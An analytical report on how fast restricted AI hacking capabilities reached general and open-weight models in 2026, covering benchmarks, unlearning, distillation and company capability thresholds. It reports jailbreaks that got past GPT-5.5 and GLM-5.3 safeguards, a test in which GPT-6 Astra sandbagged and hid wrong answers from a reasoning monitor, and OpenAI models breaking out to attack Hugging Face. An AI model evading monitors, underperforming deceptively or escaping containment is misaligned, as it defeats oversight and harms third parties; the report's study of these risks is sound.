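The closest match to a restricted model came from Anthropic's general product line. In July, Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at spotting vulnerabilities but well behind at turning them into exploits, SecurityWeek reported. Anthropic called the gap deliberate, as it had avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks. The restricted Mythos line pulled further ahead on 1 September, when Mythos 5.1 produced 245 Firefox exploits, compared with 131 for Opus 5.

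Three weeks later the gap was gone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model met or exceeded Mythos 5.1 on every cyber evaluation in the document. It also reports that, with safeguards off, Opus 5.5 scored six points higher on CyScenarioBench and three points higher on CVE Rediscovery, the test of known vulnerabilities.

CyScenarioBench is a benchmark from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. It is a useful check on the comparison with April because it counts only attacks that a model completes from start to finish. Opus 5.5 scored 67.6%, while Epoch AI's review lists 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5. Unless the tasks have become easier since June, Opus 5.5, a general model, completed more than twice as many of these attacks in September as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public in April.

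Opus 5.5 was also cheaper to run than Opus 5, by 40% according to *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic had already pitched Opus 5 as a less expensive alternative to Fable 5. Lower costs let an attacker or defender with a fixed budget examine more software for vulnerabilities.

Anthropic's restricted line regained the lead on 9 November, when the company announced Mythos 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench and 89.6% on CVE Rediscovery. For the 48 days before that, Anthropic's strongest released hacking model, by these benchmarks, was one that any customer could buy. Only its safeguards kept ordinary customers from using its full hacking ability.

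Those safeguards were mostly outside the model. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra protections it adds to its products, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested, and complied most often with requests for legitimate security work. Anthropic therefore relied heavily on its classifiers, which it judged about as robust as Fable 5.1's, and it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak.

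Six days after Opus 5.5, Anthropic released the mid-range Sonnet 5.5, which Constantin (2026) describes in *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the cyber limits it reserved* as the first Sonnet model with the cyber safeguards of the company's top models. This suggests that Anthropic no longer saw dangerous hacking skill as a problem only for its most expensive models, though it doesn't show that Sonnet 5.5 matched a Mythos model.

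It is harder to say whether OpenAI had also caught up by then. In Anthropic's table, GPT-6 Cyber scores 61% on CyScenarioBench, almost level with Mythos 5.1, but we can't infer from that score what an ordinary user of GPT-6 Astra could do. According to a note in the table, each company's score also comes from a different set of tasks. Irregular had told Epoch AI in June that the numbers were comparable between companies, so the difference in tasks may matter less than it seems.

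### What equal scores can hide

Two models can get the same score because the test is too easy for both. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 98% of its Firefox attempts, so a much better model could add only five more exploits. Anthropic has retired another test, CyberGym, for this reason. The highest possible score can also be well below 100%. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that only about 60–70% of its flaws allow a full exploit in the default setting, so a model scoring 60% may have almost nothing left to solve.

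Contamination, where a model's training data contains the answers to a test, can make the model look better than it is. Most of these benchmarks use public flaws, so a recent model's training data may include descriptions of the fix or even a working exploit. CVE Rediscovery is especially exposed because it asks for known flaws. If Opus 5.5 was trained on more recent data than Mythos 5.1, memorization could explain its three-point lead there. ExploitBench rearranges memory to stop models from copying addresses, but they could still reuse techniques from their training data.

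Scores also depend on how the tester counts. Mythos Preview's average of 9.90 flags on ExploitBench is 62% of the maximum, but OpenAI's table gives it 74.2%. OpenAI probably used another of the benchmark's measures, which pools the flags a model captures over three attempts. Readers comparing percentages from different companies could therefore mistake a difference in counting method for a big difference in skill.

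Results also depend on the token budget. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) on each of its shorter tasks so that it can compare them over time. It allows up to 100 million on the ranges, and found that performance there would probably keep improving with more. An attacker with plenty of money may therefore get more out of a model than AISI did in its tests, though a defended network would make the same attack harder.

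Companies also do much of this testing themselves. Outsiders can't repeat the OSS-Fuzz test because Anthropic keeps it private. On ExploitGym, Anthropic had the model being evaluated judge its own exploits. ExploitBench is more reassuring because, although Anthropic ran the Claude models, the benchmark's creators checked the transcripts. The claim that Opus 5.5 matched Mythos 5.1 rests mainly on Anthropic's word. Anthropic has some reason to exaggerate, since the claim helps sell Opus 5.5. But the claim also raises the awkward question of why Mythos 5.1 needed a restriction that Opus 5.5 did not, so I would not expect a company to invent it.

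### The lag in underlying and available capability

The lags below start from the restricted release of the model in the first column.

| Restricted skill | Lag in underlying capability | Lag in available capability |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's flaw-finding | About 16 days (GPT-5.5) | 108 days at most (Opus 5) |
| Mythos Preview's exploit-building | 63 days (Fable 5), or up to 115 for a near match from a rival (GPT-5.6 Sol) | More than 216 days for Anthropic's models |
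| Mythos 5.1's flaw-finding in source code | None (Fable 5.1) | None (Fable 5.1) |
| Mythos 5.1's exploit-building | None (Fable 5.1), or 21 days for a separate model (Opus 5.5) | More than 69 days for Anthropic's models |

Flaw-finding became available when Anthropic changed its policy with Opus 5 to let all users search source code for vulnerabilities. It still blocked searches of compiled binaries, the machine-readable files in which companies usually ship their software, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code. Fable 5.1 had the same rule from its first day, so ordinary users no longer had to wait for this skill. The 108 days are an upper limit because OpenAI's users may have been able to do similar work earlier with GPT-5.5.

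Safeguards still restrict exploit-building in Fable 5.1. The model has the same fallback as Fable 5 on most interfaces, and its classifiers consistently flagged requests across Anthropic's cyber tests. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 was no more useful for these tasks than Opus 4.8, which had scored 16.6% on CyScenarioBench in June. Mythos 5.1, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, scored 61.7%. If the two results are comparable, the safeguards reduced the model's measured performance on complete attacks by almost three quarters.

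These figures apply to users who don't get past the safeguards. In six hours, AISI's researchers developed a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. An attacker who found a similar jailbreak at launch could have used GPT-5.5's full flaw-finding skill about 16 days after Mythos Preview, but the model fully exploited only two of ExploitBench's 41 flaws.

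## Why do general-purpose models acquire specialist skills?

Hacking is mostly ordinary software work, and AI companies train their models to do that work because customers pay for it. Anthropic has twice tried to separate hacking skill from coding skill, first by reducing cyber ability in Claude Opus 4.7 and then by leaving targeted cyber practice out of Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 was worse at building exploits than the restricted model at the time, but Opus 5.5 closed that gap 60 days later.

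### From debugging to hacking

Suppose a customer asks a model why a video player crashes on certain files. The model reads the code, guesses where the program mishandles a length, builds a file that triggers the crash, confirms the cause in a debugger and writes a fix. An attacker wants every step except the fix, because the bug behind the crash may be a vulnerability. A model that is good at the customer's job will therefore also be good at much of the attacker's.

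Turning the crash into an exploit takes more skill. The attacker has to control what the program writes and where, work out how its memory is arranged, and then make it run the attacker's instructions. Some of this knowledge is specific to hacking, but the attacker also has to plan, use tools and keep going after many failed attempts, as in any long software job. Anthropic reports that one early tester had Opus 5.5 complete a 680,000-line code migration in less than a day, which a model can't do if it loses track of its plan or gives up at the first error. Models show the same weaknesses in CyScenarioBench's simulated attacks, where they forget earlier context, make plans that lead to dead ends or troubleshoot badly.

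Persistence alone improves results. On ExploitBench, Opus 5 captured an average of 9.62 flags in one uninterrupted attempt and 10.14 when testers told it to keep trying each time it stopped early.

Carlini and colleagues wrote in April that Anthropic had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to hack, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The Decoder reported that AISI, after testing GPT-5.5, also concluded that hacking skill is increasingly a by-product of such improvements. A company has an interest in saying that it did not train its model to hack, so AISI's test results matter more than the statement about Mythos Preview.

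The best of these results comes from Opus 5, which Anthropic says it did not deliberately train on cybersecurity tasks. On ExploitBench, Opus 5 built 99 exploits that could run any code on the target, while Opus 4.8 built two. Its average number of flags was also slightly higher than Mythos Preview's, both with and without the prompts to keep trying. Anthropic allowed up to 12 hours per attempt in July instead of the benchmark's usual five, which may have helped. On this test, a general-purpose model had reached the level of the withheld April model 108 days later.

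Specialist skills appear as a by-product only once the general skills are strong enough. Anthropic also describes the mid-range Sonnet 5 as not optimised for cyber, and it built no complete exploits on ExploitBench. According to Constantin, its successor, Sonnet 5.5, beat Anthropic's flagship on an agentic coding test. Sonnet 5.5 was also the one that needed the stricter cyber safeguards.

### Opus 4.7 and selective reduction

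Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April, nine days after Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning to lower them more than its other skills. A clean test of those efforts would compare Opus 4.7 with a copy trained the same way but without the reduction. The closest comparison outsiders can make is with the previous model, Opus 4.6.

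The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports that scores on SWE-bench Pro, a test of programming tasks, rose from 53.4% to 64.3% between the two models. Scores on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known vulnerabilities, fell slightly from 73.8% to 73.1%. If coding and hacking skills normally improve together, Anthropic may have cancelled out an expected gain in hacking without visibly weakening coding.

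A 0.7-point drop is weak evidence for that conclusion. Opus 4.7 also lost 4.4 points on BrowseComp, which tests web research, a skill Anthropic had no reason to weaken. The Opus 4.6 baseline is also unsteady. *Section 3*, a third-party summary of the Mythos Preview system card, puts Opus 4.6 at 67% on CyberGym, nearly seven points below the later figure. If test conditions can move a score that much, a drop of less than one point means little. CyberGym also does not test exploit-building.

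Anthropic didn't rely on the reduction. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*, Opus 4.7 was also the first model on which the company tried its new cyber safeguards.

### Opus 5 and the missing practice

Anthropic left something out of Opus 5's training instead of trying to suppress a skill. The table shows Anthropic's July results with safeguards off, starting with the tests where Opus 5 came closest to Mythos 5.

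| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 relative to Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 99% |
| Firefox 147, attempts with at least partial control | 172 | 218 | 225 | 97% |
| ExploitBench, exploits that can run any code | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| CyScenarioBench, challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 72% |
| Firefox 147, working exploits | 22 | 131 | 221 | 59% |
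| OSS-Fuzz, full takeovers of a program | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

Opus 5 fell behind Mythos 5 mainly when it had to complete the task. Time also mattered. The blogger thezvi points out in *Claude Opus 5* that on ExploitGym, Opus 5 was close to Mythos 5 when both had two hours and further behind when both had six.

AISI found a much smaller gap when it tested an early version of Opus 5 on whole attacks. The model completed The Last Ones in eight of ten attempts. On "Doing Life", a newer range that adds antivirus software and other basic protections, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model. It completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models, but AISI judged all three similarly capable of attacking small, weakly secured company networks from the inside. These ranges contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so an attacker may get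 through them without building the most advanced exploits. Leaving out cyber practice may therefore protect well-maintained browsers more than badly maintained office networks.

The missing practice probably widened the gap, but we can't tell from the table by how much. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic called the gap deliberate, and thezvi also attributes it partly to the avoided training. But Mythos 5 cost twice as much per token as Opus 5, which suggests it is a larger model, and a larger model might do better on the hardest tasks regardless of its training. If Mythos Preview really learned to build exploits without explicit training, general ability can be enough to produce the skill.

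### What Opus 5.5's parity implies

Anthropic said outright that it had left cyber training out of Opus 5. When Opus 5.5 caught up with the newer Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic did not say in the executive summary of the Opus 5.5 system card whether it had left that training out again.

If Anthropic did add cyber practice, the gap closed because the company dropped its July policy of holding that practice back. If it kept the policy, general improvement closed the gap in 60 days. The second explanation fits Anthropic's claim that Opus 5.5 performs at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work, since Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 share an underlying model. But in July, Opus 5 also matched Mythos 5 on many general tests and still fell short on exploits, so something besides general ability may have changed by September.

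Both explanations are worrying for anyone who wants to rely on omitted training. Under the first, the protection lasts only until the company changes its mind, which outsiders may not hear about, and under the second it lasts about two months. Anthropic could easily remove the doubt about which is correct by reporting whether each model received targeted cyber training.

The size of Opus 5.5's improvement is also less certain than it looks. Opus 5 scored 33.7% on CyScenarioBench in its July system card, but 53.0% in a September comparison by the Japanese security writer 三村 (2026), *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」公開 GPT-6 Astra・Opus 5との性能比較、サイバー能力と安全対策を整理*. The model was the same in both months, so the test or the way Anthropic ran it must have changed. Opus 5.5's score can therefore be compared with the other September figures, but not safely with Mythos Preview's earlier one, and some of the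 apparent doubling since April may come from that change.

### Could a company remove the skill?

A company that wants to do more than leave out practice on a skill can filter the model's pretraining data, the text it first learns from. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this for dangerous biology in *Deep Ignorance*. Their filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject and performed measurably no worse on unrelated tasks. However, the models could still use the information if someone supplied it in the prompt.

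The result may not carry over to hacking. A company can easily discard tutorials on writing exploits, but bug reports, security patches and explanations of memory errors teach a model both to write safe code and to break unsafe code. A filter that removes only the tutorials leaves this material in, and a strong model may work out from it how to write exploits. A broader filter would probably make the model worse at debugging, which companies selling coding assistants don't want. Writing exploits also depends less on rare facts than making a biological weapon does, and more on working persistently through a problem, an ability that filtering out documents can't remove.

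In unlearning, the company trains a finished model further to make it lose specific knowledge while keeping the rest. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tested this on hazardous knowledge, including cybersecurity. The model kept most of its general knowledge but also got worse at ordinary questions about computer security, so it would have been less useful to defenders too.

The loss is also easy to reverse. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) shows that leading unlearning methods can be undone within 16 steps of further training. These methods had evidently suppressed the knowledge without removing it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) reports more durable results from training a partly scrambled copy to imitate the unlearned model, so that the copy never acquired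 the hidden knowledge. On small models, this held up about as well as retraining from scratch on perfectly filtered data, but it used 60–80% as much computing power, which would be very expensive for a leading general-purpose model.

Opus 5's results suggest that leaving out targeted practice doesn't reduce coding skill, but it also doesn't make the missing skill any harder to add through further training. Exploits suit automatic training well because a program can check whether they work. Anyone able to train an open-weight model can add this practice, while only the company and those it permits can add it to a closed model.

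Companies also have a reason to keep part of the skill. Anthropic opened source-code searches for bugs to every Opus 5 user because finding bugs is a core part of writing secure software. It could not have offered these searches if it had removed flaw-finding from the model. Exploit-building is a better candidate for removal because few ordinary customers need it. But penetration testers do, and the company would have to maintain a separate model for them.

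### More permissive or more capable?

Some of the cyber models that companies sell separately differ from the general product only in which requests they refuse. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber and GPT-5.5-Cyber were versions of its general models, adjusted mainly to refuse fewer security requests. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2.

When the restricted model is a permissive variant of a general model, the general model already has the skill, so the skill doesn't need to reappear in a later one. AISI's GPT-5.5 results show this, since the institute tested the ordinary model and not the Cyber version. Anyone who gets past the general model's safeguards has most of what the vetted users have. The risk from the current model therefore depends on its safeguards, and changing how the next general model is trained would not reduce it.

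A variant with extra training can outperform the general model even when both have their safeguards off. OpenAI presents GPT-6 Cyber, which it introduced on 5 November, as such a model. *GPT‑6 Cyber* says OpenAI trained the model to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities and calls it more capable at finding and fixing them. The model scored 48.5% on ExploitGym, more than its predecessor, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 48.5% on ExploitGym* cites OpenAI's report that it identified 81 severe flaws in Firefox and developed 948 exploits on Linux. But beating its predecessor doesn't prove that the specialist training worked, because the underlying general model had also improved. A comparison with GPT-6 Astra on the same tasks, with Astra's safeguards off, would be more informative.

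A model with a real specialist advantage may still be weaker in its specialty than a rival's general model. On CyScenarioBench, GPT-6 Cyber scored lower than Opus 5.5, a general model from September, though the two companies' scores may not be comparable. If the ranking is right, customers could already buy a general model with more underlying hacking skill when OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber.

Targeted training seems to affect the length of the lag, since Opus 5's lack of practice probably explains part of its weakness at exploits. But the gap closed in September, and other developers had no reason to copy Anthropic's restraint. By 29 September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) had reported strong exploit-building in a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. No case yet shows that training choices can hold a gap open for long.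 Showing that would require a general model that keeps up with the same company's restricted model in coding but stays behind at exploits for several releases in a row.

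## How soon do open-weight models catch up?

The first open-weight model with strong exploit-building skill appeared a little under five months after Mythos Preview. Zhipu AI (known as Z.ai outside China) announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights, the files that make up the model, for two weeks because it thought the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. That would put the release around 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 is probably still weaker than Mythos Preview, so 143 days is the shortest reasonable estimate of the open-weight lag.

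### Why nobody can undo the release

When a company publishes a model's weights, as Stability AI did with Stable Diffusion, it gives up account checks, classifiers and the power to withdraw the model. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), users can often also undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

Z.ai's safeguards for GLM-5.3 include refusal training and separate systems that screen requests and monitor the model's work, according to the journalists Baptista and Chen. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the separate systems. Even with the safeguards in place, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic got past them 64% to 100% of the time with simple techniques. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

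Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, had already found a similar weakness in GLM-5.2, the June version. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most openly malicious requests but did not refuse any of ten exploit-building tasks that stated no malicious purpose.

Defenders benefit from open weights too. They can run the model without sending their code to another company, and no provider can take it away. Z.ai argued that small security teams and developers of free software should have advanced tools, not just the few organisations that Anthropic selects. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that the model-sharing platform Hugging Face used open-weight models to respond when OpenAI's models attacked it in July.

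### How wide is the gap?

Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones range from about three to eight months and depend heavily on the tests used. Most testers find an older closed model that scores about the same as the open one and count the months between the two releases.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four months, or 8 points, in May 2026. Both estimates use its general index, which combines many benchmarks. Tech Jack Solutions gives a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points for the later estimate, or roughly three and a half to five and a half months if 8 points equal four months. The real gap may be wider because closed companies have stronger unreleased models.

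CAISI's general estimates are longer. Signal and Syntax (2026) reports that CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model from the spring, about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI then placed GLM-5.2 level with a closed model six months older. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and matched GLM-5.2 with a closed model only 3.4 months older. Public benchmarks may overstate how capable open models are. Z.ai put GLM-5.2's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test that could not have leaked into its training data.

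AISI tested the hacking ability of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and on its simulated networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which is four months older. On The Last Ones, one of the simulated networks, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI's range of four to seven months therefore comes from two kinds of test and is not a statistical interval. AISI trusts the network result less because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

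CAISI uses results from several benchmarks to estimate each task's difficulty and each model's ability. On its scale, a 400-point gain in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten, which would raise an even chance at a task to about 91%. GLM-5.2 again came out level with Opus 4.6. It trailed Mythos Preview by much more than the error margins, capturing 21.4% (±0.9 points) of the flags on ExploitBench, compared with 57.2% (±1.1 points) for Mythos Preview.

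The most recent estimate is Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, from October. They used Epoch AI's cyber index and found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model.

| Date | Tester | Subject | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | General ability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
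| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General ability, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Lee and Barry | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so the gap seemed to be narrowing by July. The October figure doesn't show that it has widened again, because the tests and models differ. A sudden jump like Mythos Preview also distorts the measurement, because an open model that falls even slightly short of Mythos Preview gets matched with a closed model from before April. AISI warned in July that its figures could not be used to predict how soon open models would repeat the April jump.

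### The strongest Chinese models

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came out on 16 July, with its weights due by the 27th. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But K3 never reached the top tier, which requires running arbitrary code on the target, while the leading closed models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models, and it completed the attack once in ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a foothold.

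In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the security company Irregular also found that Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks and recovered from failed approaches much better than earlier open models. It had no confirmed successes on the company's hardest set of tests.

GLM-5.3 went further a month later. Japan's AI Safety Institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open model.

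In the most worrying result, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The test did not measure whether the model could have found the flaws itself, but attackers can also read published fixes.

### Anthropic's forecast

In June, Anthropic forecast that "many other AI companies" would reach the Mythos class in 6 to 12 months. As of early December, that window has only just opened, so any judgment of the forecast is provisional.

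By 23 June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) had reported that OpenAI's updated GPT-5.5-Cyber beat Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly matched Mythos Preview by the end of July. The next rival was GLM-5.3, and in September Fasano and colleagues wrote that comparable models "have now arrived".

GLM-5.3's place in the Mythos class is debatable. It can build complete exploits on its own, the ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. But if Lee and Barry count from GLM-5.3's release, their estimate puts it around the level models had reached in February, two months before Mythos Preview. Anthropic may also want its rival's model to look dangerous. Most likely, GLM-5.3 has the same kind of skill but succeeds less often.

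That makes one or two other companies, not many. Anthropic's warning about releases without safeguards has proved more accurate, since Z.ai came close to such a release within three months. These releases matter more to defenders than the number of companies, because one set of public weights is enough for every attacker who can run it.

### Could small open models already do this in April?

AISLE, the start-up that later found flaws in curl, argued that small, cheap models could do much of what Mythos Preview did. Within days of the Mythos Preview announcement, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, reported tests of such models on the flaws that Anthropic had publicised, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. For the FreeBSD flaw, he gave the models the faulty function on its own, told them that it handled data from the network and that the sender controlled one of the lengths, and asked them to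 look for vulnerabilities. All eight models found the flaw, including one that cost $0.11 per million tokens.

A flaw in the operating system OpenBSD was harder, and only one of the eight models identified the full chain of errors. Another, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, labeled the OpenBSD code safe.

These tests show that cheap models can recognise some serious flaws in an excerpt someone has already chosen. Finding a flaw in a whole codebase also requires deciding which of perhaps hundreds of thousands of files to read, following data from one part of the program to another, and dismissing code that only looks dangerous. A participant in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objected that AISLE had told the models where to look and given them hints. Fort had acknowledged in his article that he was not testing searches of whole codebases.

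False alarms are the bigger problem. Fort gave six models the repaired FreeBSD function three times each. Three models reported a vulnerability every time, and only one was right every time. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, and a model catches all ten but also flags one in ten of the sound ones. The model would raise 1,009 alarms for someone to check, and about 99% of them would be false.

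Fort answers that the system around the model can do this checking, and that cheap models can search more code for the same money. Some evidence supports this. Iozzo, in *How harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, found that open models trailed Claude Opus on harder programs but that better software around the model closed most of the gap. AISLE also points to its record of confirmed vulnerabilities and to a University of California, Berkeley, ranking that puts it first in three of eight categories. Its record shows that a skilled team could find serious flaws without Mythos Preview. But AISLE's working system uses a range of models, including Anthropic's, so the record doesn't show that a small open model could find those flaws alone.

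The claim is weakest for exploits. Mythos Preview's FreeBSD attack code was too long to send in one request, so the model split it across 15. None of the small models proposed this. Several suggested other solutions, which Fort did not test.

### How capability spreads

Other developers can learn from published methods without repeating the failures behind them. They may not need to train a new base model either. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", the training that follows a model's initial learning from a large body of text. Z.ai therefore took about two months to make the improvement that Japan's institute measured, without training a new base model.

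Computing also gets cheaper, so more people can run a capable model. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home graphics card matched the best AI performance within a year. AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is a more direct way to copy ability. The student model learns only from the teacher's answers, so a classifier that blocks exploits also keeps them out of a rival's training data. That might explain why Kimi K3 did better on a simulated network than at building exploits. The Decoder suggests distillation as a possible cause of this weakness, but that is speculation. A rival can also train a model to build exploits through automated practice, without a teacher.

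*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper computing. More actors reach a given level of ability, while the leading actors use the same savings to move further ahead. Both effects were visible in June. In yaroslavvb's comparison, GLM-5.2 scored 51, which closed models had reached only 3.4 months earlier, but Fable 5 was already at 60.

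The lag in this case depends on the first effect, because Mythos Preview's level stays fixed while others approach it. Axios quotes Pukar Hamal, head of the company SecurityPal AI, who doubts China can build a competitive frontier model, since US companies have the most chips and data. He may be right about who leads, but an attacker doesn't need the leading model to break into a company that hasn't installed last year's updates. A lead helps defenders only if they use the stronger models to find flaws first and repair them.

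### How long safeguards matter

Suppose open-weight models take eight months to match a restricted model, and its developer follows a two-month preview with a general release that has safeguards. For the first two months, only vetted users have the capability. For the next six, everyone else can use the model, but the safeguards limit their access to the capability. After that, an attacker can download an open-weight model of the same strength, so the safeguards add little protection against misuse of that capability.

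If the open-weight lag is only four months, the six months shrink to two. If a reliable jailbreak spreads in month three, attackers get the capability five months early. A rival's closed model with weak safeguards would have a similar effect.

The actual 2026 figures were closer to the short version. Anthropic's preview lasted 63 days, and about 80 more passed before GLM-5.3's weights were due. Fable 5 was switched off for 19 of those roughly 80 days.

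The catch-up period starts again with each stronger model. Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, is better at hacking than Mythos Preview. If open-weight models took eight months to match it, its safeguards would matter until late May 2027, even if those models had matched Mythos Preview long before then.

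## What do capability thresholds require of a successor?

A capability threshold usually requires a company to protect a successor well enough before releasing it, and the company judges what is enough. The threshold does not normally specify who may use the model or for how long. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra its highest cyber rating on 1 September 2026 and began releasing it two days later. Anthropic has no formal cyber threshold, so its decision to restrict Mythos Preview was a separate judgement.

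### How a threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance by a company, that triggers stronger protections. The company tests a model and, if the results reach the threshold, applies the protections listed for it.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff first run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, so that the tests measure underlying capability. Each test has a score, set in advance, that indicates the model may have reached a capability threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and can order deeper testing by experts. It also reviews a report on the safeguards and the remaining risk. It then recommends whether to release the model, and OpenAI's leaders decide.

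The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company gives no figure for how much risk may remain.

Restricting access is only one way to meet this standard. OpenAI can also argue that malicious users won't get dangerous help from the model, or that its monitors will catch them in time. If either argument is strong enough, OpenAI can release the model to everyone. A successor may need little new work, since OpenAI expects to reuse many safeguards from one release to the next. For example, it rated GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, two cheaper models related to Astra, High and gave them the safeguards it had built for GPT-5.6.

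Capability tests only work if the model tries its best. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of dangerous knowledge in which researchers told Astra to give wrong answers on purpose and hide it. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of these answers, compared with nearly 100% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so this doesn't show that it would do this without being told to. But a model that did could be rated less capable than it is and get weaker safeguards than it needs.

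### What the three policies require for cyber

OpenAI defines two levels of cyber capability, High and Critical. A model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It is Critical if, without human help, it can build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems". It is also Critical if it can invent and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a broad goal.

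At both levels, OpenAI can release a model only if the safeguards are sufficient for the risk. The main difference is in development. If a model is Critical, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls for that level. Such a model could do harm before release, for example by breaking out of a test environment, as less capable OpenAI models did in July when they attacked Hugging Face.

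The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had one capability threshold for cyber risks. A model reaches it if it helps attackers enough to add severe expected harm. The company must then argue in writing that its safeguards are adequate, and an internal body must accept that argument before general release. Like OpenAI's rule, this one sets no minimum period of restricted access.

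Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no cyber threshold. The July version lists four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one for automated research. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic attributed the restriction to the model's large increase in capabilities. A commenter in *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* quotes the same document as saying that the decision to restrict the model "does not stem from" the policy's requirements.

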